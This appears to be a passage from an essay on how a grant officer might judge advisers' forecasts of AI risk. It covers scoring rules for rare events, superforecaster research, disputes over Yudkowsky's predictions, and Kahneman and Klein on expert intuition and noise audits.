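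The numbers are so large because F and G give different answers to only one question in 100. On those questions, G's exaggeration worsens her Brier score by about 0.00003 on average, or 0.0000003 averaged over all her questions. Chance typically moves the score on a single question by several hundred thousand times that overall average.

A tournament would need fewer questions, because everyone in it answers the same ones and most of the luck cancels out. Under the same assumptions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough with either score. If the organizers could somehow ask only about events with a true probability below 1 percent, about 1,000 would be enough. The trillion figure therefore overstates the difficulty, but even 1,000 such questions would be a huge undertaking, and very few of them could resemble an AI catastrophe.

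Long delays are a third obstacle, which reciprocal scoring partly overcomes. Organizers reward forecasters for predicting one another's estimates, so they can score forecasts without waiting for the event. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this worked as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. But forecasters who share a mistake about AI can predict one another perfectly, and so score well despite being wrong.

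### One percent or one in a thousand

A smaller example shows how little an officer learns when nothing happens. Suppose two forecasters answer the same 100 questions about unlikely, independent events. One gives each event a 1 percent chance and the other gives each 0.1 percent.

| | Forecaster who says 1% | Forecaster who says 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, if she is right, that none of the 100 events happens | 37% | 90% |
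| Brier score if none happens | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Brier score if one happens | 0.00990 | 0.00998 |

If none of the events happens, the result favors the lower figure by 90 to 37, or about 2.5 to 1, which is weak evidence for choosing between estimates that differ by a factor of ten. An officer would need about 330 questions without a single event before the odds reached 20 to 1. The record is almost no use to her for comparing estimates of 0.1 percent or lower. If a third forecaster had said one in a million, the result would favor that estimate over the second forecaster's by only 1.1 to 1.

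If a single event occurred, the evidence would instead favor the first forecaster by about 4 to 1, yet the two forecasters' Brier scores would still differ by less than 0.0001. Real questions about AI are also rarely independent. If 100 possible disasters all depend on whether companies can control their most capable systems, the fact that none of them happened may amount to only a few separate pieces of evidence.

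The same arithmetic rewards people who always predict that nothing will change. Suppose some catastrophe has a true chance of 2 percent a year. One forecaster says 2 percent every year and another says zero. There is about a two-in-three chance that 20 years will pass without the catastrophe, in which case the second forecaster will have a perfect score and the first a slightly worse one. If the catastrophe first happens in year 50, their Brier scores over the whole period will be nearly the same, at 0.0196 for the first and 0.0200 for the second. The logarithmic score would give the second forecaster an infinite penalty, but only after the catastrophe, too late to warn the officer.

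An officer who picks advisers by their results in quiet years will tend to select people who expect little change, whether or not they have good reasons for it. This is Case C again, because the events that would expose a complacent forecaster are missing from the record. Asking about many different rare events helps, but there is no such set of questions for human extinction. With 100 independent events at 2 percent each, there is only a 13 percent chance that none happens, so a forecaster who always says zero will probably be proved wrong.

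### Calibration belongs to the whole record

A more recent essay, Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, raises a different objection about what calibration measures. When a superforecaster gives a ceasefire a 17 percent chance, the number is useful because she has said 17 percent about hundreds of other things and roughly 17 percent of them happened. Calibration is therefore a property of her overall forecasting policy, not of any single estimate. She became calibrated on questions with short deadlines and many similar past cases, where she could adjust when she was wrong. An estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity has none of these advantages.

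Good calibration overall can hide poor judgment on one subject. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 17 percent on 1,000 occasions, 950 of them about politics and 50 about new technology. If 160 of the political events and 17 of the technological ones happen, the total is 177 out of 1,000, very close to her forecast. But the technological events happened 34 percent of the time, twice as often as she predicted. An officer who wants advice about technology would have to look at those 50 questions separately, and one who wants advice about extinction would find no questions about it in her record.

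Cosmos Institute also objects that no outcome could show an estimate of 30 percent to be wrong, since both survival and catastrophe are compatible with it. That is true of any forecast between 0 and 100 percent for a single event, including the ceasefire, but the ceasefire forecast is easier to trust because people have checked similar forecasts. The argument therefore depends on how similar the cases must be, and here Cosmos Institute draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek. AI-caused extinction could count as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a whole species or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different probability, and Cosmos Institute sees no principled way to choose between them.

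### Accountability without a final score

Defenders of explicit probabilities reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible, but "negligible" may mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a million to another. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable.

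An officer can also use numbers to hold advisers to account for events along the way. Suppose one adviser puts the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down a national power grid by a certain date at 2 percent and another puts it at 80 percent. If the attack happens, it favors the second adviser's estimate by 40 to 1. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, now does something similar on a larger scale. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which AI models estimate the chances of catastrophes. Harford (2026) explains in *The problem with P(doom)* that these range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. He points out that people can observe the smaller losses, which might tell them something about the larger risks.

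Narayanan and Kapoor discuss asteroids, for which scientists can make that inference. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use the relationship between asteroid size and impact frequency to estimate how often to expect impacts larger than any they have seen. Nobody has found a comparable relationship for AI. The second adviser would deserve more trust about cyberattacks, but her estimate of the probability of extinction might still be off by a factor of ten.

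### Acting without a reliable number

Another reply is that decision-makers can't avoid relying on some estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety rule would cost $10 billion and reduce the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and that the catastrophe would do $50 trillion of damage. If the chance is 1 percent, the rule is worth $50 billion and the government should adopt it. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the rule is worth $5 billion, less than it costs. A government that rejects the rule is acting as though the lower figure were closer to the truth, whether or not anyone writes an estimate down.

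The critics answer that institutions often act sensibly without such a number. Cosmos Institute notes that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap and reversible measures, and decide in advance what evidence would make them do more. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that would help in many possible futures, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, along with research and monitoring to reduce the uncertainty. In May 2026 they added that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm.

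This advice leaves fewer decisions that depend on a disputed probability, but some remain. An officer with a fixed budget must still divide it between AI and pandemics, and a government must still adopt or reject the costly rule. So the defenders are right that the officer needs an estimate, but her need doesn't make a forecaster's record a better source for one. She can work out what she would do at 1 percent and at 0.1 percent, and if the answers differ, she will have to look at the reasons behind each figure.

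### The questions that aren't rare

The critics concede more about forecasts of everyday AI strategy, such as next year's models or the fate of a bill, than about forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has shown skill at predicting AI milestones is likely to predict future ones well. When they republished their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they stressed that their objection applies only to forecasts of existential risk. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI, which he considers extremely valuable. Cosmos Institute praises researchers who bet early that AI models would keep improving predictably as they grew larger, because events could have proved them wrong.

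But people can agree about milestones and still disagree about what will follow them. In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The article sets out how much the two sides agree about the near future despite their deep disagreement about the long run. Both sides expected, for example, that existing benchmarks would probably reach their ceilings by 2028 while AI systems went on failing at some routine real-world tasks. When both sides make the same short-term predictions, scoring those predictions can't show which side is right about the long term.

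The argument about small probabilities therefore still holds against the replies. If one adviser says 1 percent and the other 0.1 percent, no record that either could realistically build would show which of them is closer. The claim that ordinary forecasting skill is irrelevant to such questions is weaker, and the critics don't hold to it consistently. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if people give these figures any weight, they should prefer the superforecasters'. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who thinks such predictions tell us little about the world, also considers the superforecasters probably closer to the truth, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Both preferences make sense only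 if some skill carries over from ordinary questions to extraordinary ones, and the thought experiment about an alien landing can't show whether it does.

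## The view that a forecasting record is the best evidence available

The foundation officer has to trust someone, because she has money to give out. If she ignores her advisers' forecasting records, she will probably judge them by their credentials, their fame or how well they speak. Defenders of forecasting records argue that these are worse guides, even on questions that no record covers.

### How a novice can choose between experts

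Plato wondered how someone who isn't a doctor could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up a modern version of the problem, in which two apparent experts disagree and a novice must decide which to trust more. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, signs of bias, and their past records.

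A novice has trouble judging experts by their arguments, because she often can't tell whether the premises are true or support the conclusion. She may notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves several unanswered, which Goldman accepts as a fallible sign of expertise. He is warier of quick, smooth answers, since a skilled debater can give them without knowing more.

Bias is often easier to spot. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. But looking for bias won't help the officer if both her advisers stand to gain from the grants they recommend, or if everyone in a field shares the same bias.

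Counting the experts on each side can mislead her too, because some may simply be repeating others. Suppose expert X believes a claim, H. If the officer learns this, she should multiply her odds on H by

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

If a second expert, Y, agrees, she should multiply again by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

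Suppose, with invented figures, that X believes 80 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones. His belief in a claim doubles the odds that it is true, and an equally accurate expert who reached the same view independently would double them again. But if Y follows X 90 percent of the time whether X is right or wrong, Y is as likely to agree with X about a false claim as about a true one, so his agreement adds no evidence, and neither would that of fifty such followers. AI strategists read one another's work and often know one another, so the officer can't assume that ten who agree have given her ten independent opinions.

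Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and facts those experts consider basic. The value of a credential therefore depends on the judgment of the experts who award it.

He thinks past records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can use them because a statement that only an expert can assess today may become one that anybody can check later. Few people can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the city can look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something other people don't. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs keep working, especially when there were so many possible repairs that a lucky guess was unlikely.

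Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find out experts' track records. A juror, for example, cannot look up how often each expert witness has been right. Experts with proven records can help by vouching for others or training them. But predicting eclipses and repairing cars give much clearer feedback than AI strategy does, and nobody yet has a proven record on AI's long-run effects that would qualify them to vouch for others. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and recommends giving up the problem as Goldman framed it, but the officer still has to decide which grant to make.

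### From Tetlock's experts to superforecasters

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock checked more than 80,000 forecasts made over about two decades by 284 people who advised or commented on politics for a living. They typically gave probabilities for three outcomes, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better than most of the experts. Specialists did little better in their own fields than well-informed outsiders, and the experts the media consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues.

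These results are discouraging about political experts, but they also support scoring forecasts. Credentials and fame had made the experts look reliable, and only their scored forecasts showed otherwise. The scores also showed that experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who fitted everything to one big theory.

In 2011 a research agency of the American intelligence services started a forecasting tournament. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered it with a team called the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers assigned probabilities to world events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. Most questions closed within a year, and the volunteers could revise their forecasts as the news changed.

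Mellers and colleagues analyzed two years of the tournament in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), covering more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. Differences in accuracy between forecasters were surprisingly consistent over time. People did better if they scored higher on tests of cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Training in probability also helped, as did working in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons.

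After each year, the organizers picked the most accurate 2 percent or so, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. About 70 percent of superforecasters stayed in the top 2 percent the following year, compared with the roughly 2 percent expected by luck. Working together probably helped them, so their later success doesn't measure individual skill alone. Even so, their rankings were far more stable than those of Kahneman's investment advisers, whose rankings in one year were almost no guide to the next.

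The tournament counts against Kahneman and Klein's view that Tetlock's experts did badly because politics offers almost no reliable cues. If there were almost no reliable cues to the next year's politics, no forecaster could have stayed ahead for long. Their claim may still hold for forecasts decades ahead, which the tournament didn't test. Comparing the two studies also can't show why the volunteers succeeded, because they were different people from Tetlock's experts, answered questions about the nearer future, and got more feedback.

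### Does good judgment generalize?

Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise suggests that someone skilled at forecasting elections might have no skill at anything else. Mellers and colleagues tested this in *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017) by giving superforecasters laboratory tasks unrelated to predicting world events. Some measured whether people judged similar cases alike and different cases differently. Others measured whether their answers obeyed the rules of probability, such as the rule that two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all.

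On each kind of test, the superforecasters matched or outperformed less accurate forecasters and undergraduates with no forecasting experience. This is some evidence that a good forecasting record reflects a broader ability. But a person's judgments about AI policy can be perfectly consistent with one another and still be wrong. General intelligence might also explain much of the result, in which case the officer could learn some of the same things from an ability test.

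People can also forecast well without a tournament to practice in. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, which analysts had made in their ordinary work. They found that the forecasts were very well calibrated and distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't. Senior analysts did better than junior ones. When the probabilities were off, the analysts had usually been too cautious.

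The Canadian analysts did this without the regular scoring that tournament forecasters get. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organizations don't track their accuracy and so don't know how good their forecasts are. The analysts may have learned from less formal feedback, since people who follow a region every day usually notice when a war they thought unlikely breaks out.

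Many of the questions may also have been easy. In Policy Options, Mandel gave the example of a forecast that either of two countries was very unlikely (a 1 in 10 chance) to decide to launch an offensive war within six months. If such wars start in only 1 percent of similar cases, someone who knows nothing about the countries and says 10 percent every time will get an average Brier score of 0.018, which looks excellent. Unlike that person, the Canadian analysts could apparently tell likely events from unlikely ones, but that is easy when the difference is obvious. Mandel and Barnes found that the analysts were worse at telling them apart on harder questions.

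Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, welcomed the study but worried that these analysts could not be fairly compared with the experts in Tetlock's earlier research. The analysts had made forecasts for their own reports, while Tetlock's experts had answered a researcher's questions. To find out how much the analysts' expertise contributed, researchers would need other people to answer the same questions with the same information.

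### Using the near future to judge the distant future

Defenders of forecasting records need a further argument to use them to judge forecasts about AI in 2050. They can say that near-term and long-term forecasting require some of the same habits, such as looking for similar past cases, considering other explanations and changing one's mind when the evidence changes. On this argument, a short-term record shows who has these habits, and people who have them are more likely to think well about the long term too.

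Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) offers a half-joking version of this view. Someone who wants to know which economists to believe without studying economics could look for those who accepted early on that people had reached the Americas before the Clovis culture, when most experts thought the idea bizarre. If good reasoning is a general ability, economists who were right about a confused debate in archaeology should do better in their own field. But some may simply have liked unpopular ideas, one of which happened to be right. To distinguish them from the good reasoners, that person would have to check what other fringe ideas the economists had believed.

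Predictions about the distant future can also depend on nearer events. Suppose an adviser expects governments to take over AI companies by 2035, after a series of accidents that begins in 2027. If 2027 and 2028 pass without an accident, that scenario becomes less likely. Such evidence helps the officer only when her advisers' near-term predictions differ, and those of the *AI 2027* and AI as Normal Technology teams largely didn't.

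The argument also assumes that some people can predict the distant future better than chance. To test this, Holden Karnofsky (2022) examined old predictions in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), asked Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their science fiction rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched only their nonfiction, covering 475 files, or about a third of it. It rated how difficult each prediction was and whether it came true.

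Karnofsky looked at predictions that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein made at least 30 years ahead. Asimov got about half of his right, including some that were far from obvious, such as his 1964 prediction that people would use telephone screens to study documents and photographs. Clarke was right about as often, but Karnofsky found his successes less impressive. Heinlein was right about 35 percent of the time, and some of his successes were easy, such as predicting that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky concluded that the three were mediocre as a group but not clueless, and he expected people who study AI carefully to do better than novelists guessing casually.

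Karnofsky acknowledged that he had no benchmark for a good score, and that other readers might judge the predictions differently. Even deciding what someone predicted can be difficult. Karnofsky was impressed that Heinlein had written that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, until he found another text in which Heinlein said the cold would be conquered. A reader who found only one of these texts could count the prediction as a success or a failure, depending on which one it was.

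The choice of futurists also matters. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, the programmer Dan Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and concluded, contrary to Karnofsky, that their record was quite bad overall. A response, *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, objected that Luu evaluated such records very differently. Luu also noted that few people now making predictions decades ahead have had time to build a record, so he looked for methods that had worked in the past.

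None of this tests whether good short-term forecasters make better long-term ones. A test would require both kinds of prediction from the same people, and Karnofsky left out the few predictions in Arb's collection that were for dates less than 30 years ahead.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's predictions

People have also used past predictions to argue about whom to trust on AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped develop and popularize the argument that advanced AI could kill everyone, and by 2022 he was writing as though this was almost certain. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, thought many people gave this estimate too much weight because of who had made it. He argued that Yudkowsky deserved no more deference on the size of the risk than any other smart person who had thought about it for a long time.

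Garfinkel cited a series of dramatic predictions by Yudkowsky. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team would build AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a small group finding a few deep insights and building an AI that could rapidly improve itself, without much computing power. Garfinkel thought this prediction looked badly overconfident by 2022, because AI progress had depended on huge amounts of computing power and data.

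Some critics objected to counting the oldest statements. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology prediction, and he had disavowed his early work. One commenter compared it to a foolish high school essay. Garfinkel replied that few young people conclude that a technology will soon kill everyone, found an organization in response and devote years to it. He also considered the prediction strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one. Someone who has learned from a mistake is less likely to repeat it, but Garfinkel said he hadn't seen Yudkowsky draw lessons from these errors.

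Other examples weren't predictions with settled outcomes. Garfinkel criticized Yudkowsky for treating some early arguments about AI risk as nearly conclusive, but people who still accepted those arguments didn't see this as a mistake. The debate with Hanson was also hard to score. Garfinkel noted that Yudkowsky had been more reasonable on some points, and that Hanson had praised a project that later looked like a dead end.

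Garfinkel openly said that he had cherry-picked the examples. He thought this was fair because Yudkowsky already had a very high reputation and often drew attention to his own successes. He later explained that he had read many old papers and mailing lists, formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record and used the examples that came to mind. He also agreed that his post hadn't adequately supported its main claim about deference.

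A list of failures can show that someone's record isn't nearly perfect, but it can't show how he compares with his colleagues unless someone searches their old writing just as thoroughly. Arb's method was fairer in this respect, because it collected predictions by a common procedure before anyone knew how the writers would score. A tournament is fairer still, since the organizers choose the questions and everyone's answers count.

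An AI safety researcher raised a different objection, arguing that a mixed record is unavoidable for people who break new ground and that many people have cleaner records only because they never made a big claim. He would defer to Yudkowsky mainly about which ideas to take seriously, where exact probabilities matter less. Garfinkel answered that having an idea early doesn't make someone the best judge of whether it is true. For instance, the first person to take the Covid-19 lab-leak theory seriously isn't necessarily the best person to ask about it now.

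Another commenter pointed out that people with budgets do need probabilities. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would also kill everyone matters in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is 50 percent, preventing the pandemic matters in half of them. The researcher suggested adjusting Yudkowsky's estimates for overconfidence but still giving his broader view considerable weight. The officer could do the same with an adviser who has good ideas but a record of extreme predictions.

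### How good does a record have to be?

A forecasting record can be weak evidence and still be the best the officer has, as long as it separates good advisers from bad ones better than credentials, fame or fluency do. As an invented example, suppose half of all advisers have sound judgment about long-run AI strategy.

| What the officer learns | Share of sound advisers with it | Share of unsound advisers with it | Chance that an adviser with it is sound |
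|---|---|---|---|
| Strong forecasting record | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| Prestigious job | 33% | 30% | 52% |
| Fluent speaker | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In this example, she would be wrong about 40 percent of the advisers she trusted because of their records, but she would do worse by relying on prestige or fluency. She can also combine signs. If records and prestige are independent within each group, an adviser with both a good record and prestige has about a 62 percent chance of being sound.

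Research on ordinary questions, including Tetlock's finding about famous experts, gives some support to this ranking. Wintle, Fidler and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who would do best, but their predictions were a poor guide to how people performed.

These studies, though, measured success on questions with known answers, which favors past success on similar questions as a predictor. They don't show that a forecasting record is better than credentials at identifying sound advice about AI in 2050. A record could even mislead the officer if it mostly reflects an expectation that little will change, which can score well in quiet years. The defenders therefore have good evidence that records beat reputation for near-term forecasts, but their claim about long-run strategy depends on how much of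 that forecasting skill carries over.

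## The view that strategic judgment should be assessed by knowledge and reasoning

The foundation officer could also judge her two advisers by what they know and how they reason. She might ask what they know about AI companies, why they expect a new regulator to work and what would change their minds. People who favor this approach think that some strategists are better than others, but that their skill is specific to a subject and may not show up in a general forecasting record.

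### Noticing what doesn't fit

Klein's research on experienced people at work gives this view its best support. His experts recognize familiar situations and also notice when a situation is unfamiliar. Kahneman and Klein count this second ability as a sign of real expertise, and they give the example of physicians who realize that a case doesn't fit any category they know and deliberately search for the true diagnosis.

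A strategist might also find a flaw in a plan by running it through in her head, as Klein's fire commanders do. Suppose a government proposes an AI regulator, and most commentators assume it will work like the regulators they already know. A former official notices that the bill gives the regulator no power to demand information. She imagines its first year, in which it asks a company for safety test results, the company refuses, and nothing happens. She hasn't stated a probability, and a forecasting tournament would probably never include a question about the flaw.

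Chess suggests why researchers in Klein's tradition rely on colleagues to identify experts. Kahneman and Klein note that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters couldn't find on their own, but that weaker players could see the two were right once someone led them through the position.

Kahneman objects that respect isn't the same as accuracy. AI strategists rarely see results that would show the difference. Even with plenty of feedback, baseball scouts often overlooked important facts about players and gave too much weight to their appearance. *Noise* (2021), which Kahneman later wrote with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, uses the term "respect-experts" for people whose professional peers hold them in high regard, according to SuperSummary's study guide. A consistent, fluent adviser could easily become a respect-expert even if their advice is wrong.

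### Should executives trust their intuition?

Executives' largest decisions resemble AI strategy more than firefighting does, since a company rarely enters a new market or buys a rival, and the results may take years to appear. In a joint interview with Kahneman in McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that none of these decisions take place in high-validity environments, but that they have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. He wanted executives to test an intuition by imagining how each option might turn out, including how it might go wrong.

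Kahneman was more doubtful. He trusted surgeons who had done the same operation many times, but he was wary of intuition about problems that were unique or nearly so. For example, an executive might feel sure that a product will succeed without considering that a rival may already be ahead. In a later interview, which appears in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), he said he didn't think chief executives faced many problems on which they had intuitive expertise, because they hadn't had the chance to develop it.

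Kahneman and Klein both worried about how organizations choose leaders. Kahneman thought selection favors lucky risk takers over wise ones, and that hindsight then makes the leaders and their admirers trust the leaders' instincts even more. Klein agreed that senior executives are good at making others confident in their judgment, even when that judgment has no strong basis. Strategists who made one bold bet on an AI company may owe their reputations to the same kind of luck.

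Klein preferred leaders like a lieutenant general he had met, who spent his first year in Iraq challenging his own assumptions. By the end of that year, the general had a completely different view of how to do things, and he hadn't lost credibility. The officer could ask her advisers what they have changed their minds about and why. Their answers would help her judge how they handle evidence, although people can also change their minds for the worse.

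She could also use Klein's "premortem", which Kahneman admired. Before a project starts, the team imagines that it has failed badly, and everyone takes two minutes to write down the reasons. An adviser who can't think of any way a new regulator might fail probably doesn't know much about regulators, though one who thinks of ten may still be wrong to recommend creating it. Klein also designed the exercise to improve plans rather than to rank the people who make them.

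### Good researchers and good strategists

Neel Nanda, in *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes* (2025), complains that people trust his views on strategy too much. Nanda works at Google DeepMind on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. After his talks, people often ask whether this research will help make AI safe, or whether it matters if some companies ignore safety. He is happy to answer but thinks they wrongly assume that a good researcher must also be a good strategist.

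Nanda's main reason is that interpretability research gives clearer feedback than strategy does. An interpretability researcher can run experiments and often learn from them that an idea was wrong. A strategist has to extend past trends and draw analogies, and may find it hard to tell whether the result is nonsense. Nanda thinks some researchers thrive on feedback and do much worse without it. They may form a bad opinion about strategy and never correct it, because they never see strong enough evidence against it.

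He calls research records weak evidence in his summary and moderate evidence in the body of the post, but far from sufficient in both. He gives more weight to groundbreaking work, such as Chris Olah's early research on "circuits" inside AI models, especially if someone has done it more than once. But he argues that even such work shows an ability to pursue ambitious research goals, not necessarily to pick the ones that will matter when artificial general intelligence arrives.

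Nanda thinks a strategist needs enough technical knowledge to notice when she is deeply confused, or else ready access to experts who can tell her. She should also have some idea of what a technique might eventually do and where it will fall short. She has little need to write efficient code or know every recent paper. But she does need to understand several subjects that most researchers, including Nanda, weren't selected for knowing:

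- what future AI systems will be able to do, and what their psychology will be like
- the political situation around AI development, such as whether a government will start a "Manhattan Project" for it
- which companies are likely to build general AI first, and whether it makes sense to think of a single winner
- how much companies and governments will be willing to sacrifice for safety
- whether a catastrophe is more likely to come from loss of control, misuse, accidents or something else

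The officer could use this list to question her advisers. Someone who recommends a new regulator should know what powers existing regulators have and how companies have responded to them. But much of the list has no agreed answers. Nobody can yet confirm who understands the psychology of future AI systems, so an examiner would have to judge the candidate's opinions by her own. Nanda himself warns that people's views often reflect those of the people they talk to most.

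### How to recognize a good strategist

In the comments on the post, someone who works on AI policy largely agreed but thought the type of research mattered. The commenter argued that interpretability may be poor preparation for strategy because its feedback is so good, and that slower fields, such as research on AI's effects on society, might train people better. That is possible, since people in slower fields have to get used to weighing inconclusive evidence, but they also get less feedback on which of their conclusions are wrong.

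Nanda asked how the commenter could tell who was good in such fields. The commenter thought forecasting success was a reasonable guide but doubted its value for questions with long time horizons. The commenter mostly looked at whether someone had influenced policy, such as by holding a senior government job or helping to shape export controls, or had come up with a major idea, often by spotting something missing years before it became relevant.

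Nanda replied that political influence seemed a very different skill, because many influential politicians had been incompetent in other ways. He thought spotting a problem early was an important special case of a good forecasting record. The commenter agreed but pointed out that nobody measures it with a Brier score.

An unscored record of this kind is easy to misread because people remember the warnings that came true. Suppose someone names 50 neglected problems, each with an independent 5 percent chance of becoming important. There is a 92 percent chance that at least one will, and the person may then look farsighted. To judge the record fairly, the officer would need the whole list.

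Another reader asked how to evaluate strategic opinions, especially since many people who have shown strategic skill also have an agenda. Nanda said he had no great answer and hadn't found anything much better than looking for people with a good record of non-trivial predictions, or people with coherent models of the world whose predictions seemed correct. He thought the second sign was vaguer and would mislead him more often. He also gave credit to people whose views on subjects he knew well had at first seemed wrong or even ridiculous to him but had later convinced him. This test excludes people who only told him what he already believed, but it depends on his having been right to change his mind.

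He rejects research success as a substitute for strategic skill, but he relies partly on predictions to identify that skill, which brings him close to the defenders of forecasting records. Unlike them, he wants predictions that were hard to make and some understanding of the reasoning behind them.

One commenter in the discussion argued that technical alignment, government strategy, the welfare of AI systems and the growth of AI capabilities differ so much that an expert on one will be well behind the experts on the others, which would be a case of fractionated expertise. Nanda thought that someone who had thought at length about AI in general could still say something useful about a new question, though less reliably. If the commenter is right, the officer needs a different adviser for each kind of grant.

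### Judging the process

Many professionals make judgments, such as a teacher's grade or a magistrate's sentence, that no later event will prove right or wrong. An assessor can still ask whether the process behind them was sound. According to SuperSummary, *Noise* says that good judgment depends on what people know, how well they think and how they think. The book recommends breaking complex judgments into parts and controlling the order in which people receive information.

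In the McKinsey interview, Kahneman suggested a checklist for strategic decisions, covering whether the information came from several sources or from one that people had repeated, whether the leader's opinion was influencing everyone else, and where each number came from. Klein liked checklists for repetitive tasks, such as preparing an aircraft for takeoff, but thought they worked less well in ambiguous situations, where it takes expertise to tell whether a condition has been met. Kahneman replied that people need checklists most in such situations, because a checklist may curb their overconfidence even when it can't prevent errors.

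The officer could use his questions to catch careless advice. But a careful adviser might answer them all well and still be wrong if nobody yet has the information that would settle the matter.

Noise is unwanted variation between judgments that ought to agree. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman explains that nobody can detect it in a single judgment, because it is a statistical property of many. He and his coauthors therefore recommend a noise audit, which compares the judgments of people who do the same job, such as emergency physicians. A foundation could ask ten advisers to assess the same proposal separately. If one said it had a 5 percent chance of preventing a disaster and another said 80 percent, at least one of them would be badly wrong, though the audit couldn't show which. Nanda similarly said in the discussion of his post that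 the people who seem competent disagree too much to be all that correct.

Agreement would be only mildly reassuring if the ten had influenced one another beforehand. In an experiment that Kahneman describes, people guess how many coins are in a jar. Averaging more guesses improves accuracy if people guess separately, but if they hear one another's guesses, they come to share errors.

### Measuring skill without the right answers

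David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a way to measure skill without an answer key in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argued that experts must respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index combines the two requirements:

index = variation between answers to different cases / variation between answers to the same case

In an invented example, three advisers rate three grant proposals from 0 to 10. A month later they rate the same proposals again, with the names changed so that the advisers don't recognize them.

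| Adviser | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, then 3 | 5, then 6 | 8, then 9 | 36 |
| B | 4, then 8 | 7, then 3 | 5, then 9 | 0.25 |
| C | 9, then 8 | 6, then 5 | 3, then 2 | 36 |

Adviser A's average ratings for the three proposals are 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5, and her overall average is 5.5. The officer calculates the top of the fraction by adding the squared distances of the three averages from the overall average (9 + 0 + 9), multiplying by the two ratings per proposal, and dividing by one less than the number of proposals, which gives 18. She calculates the bottom by adding the squared distances of the six ratings from their own proposal's average (6 × 0.25) and dividing by three, which gives 0.5. Adviser A's index is 18 / 0.5 = 36. Adviser B's two ratings of the same proposal differ so much that his index is only 0.25.

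Adviser C gets the same score as A, although he ranks the proposals in the opposite order. Either of them might be basing his ratings on how well the proposals are written. Weiss and Shanteau acknowledged that a high score is necessary for expertise but doesn't guarantee it, because a judge can respond very consistently to something irrelevant.

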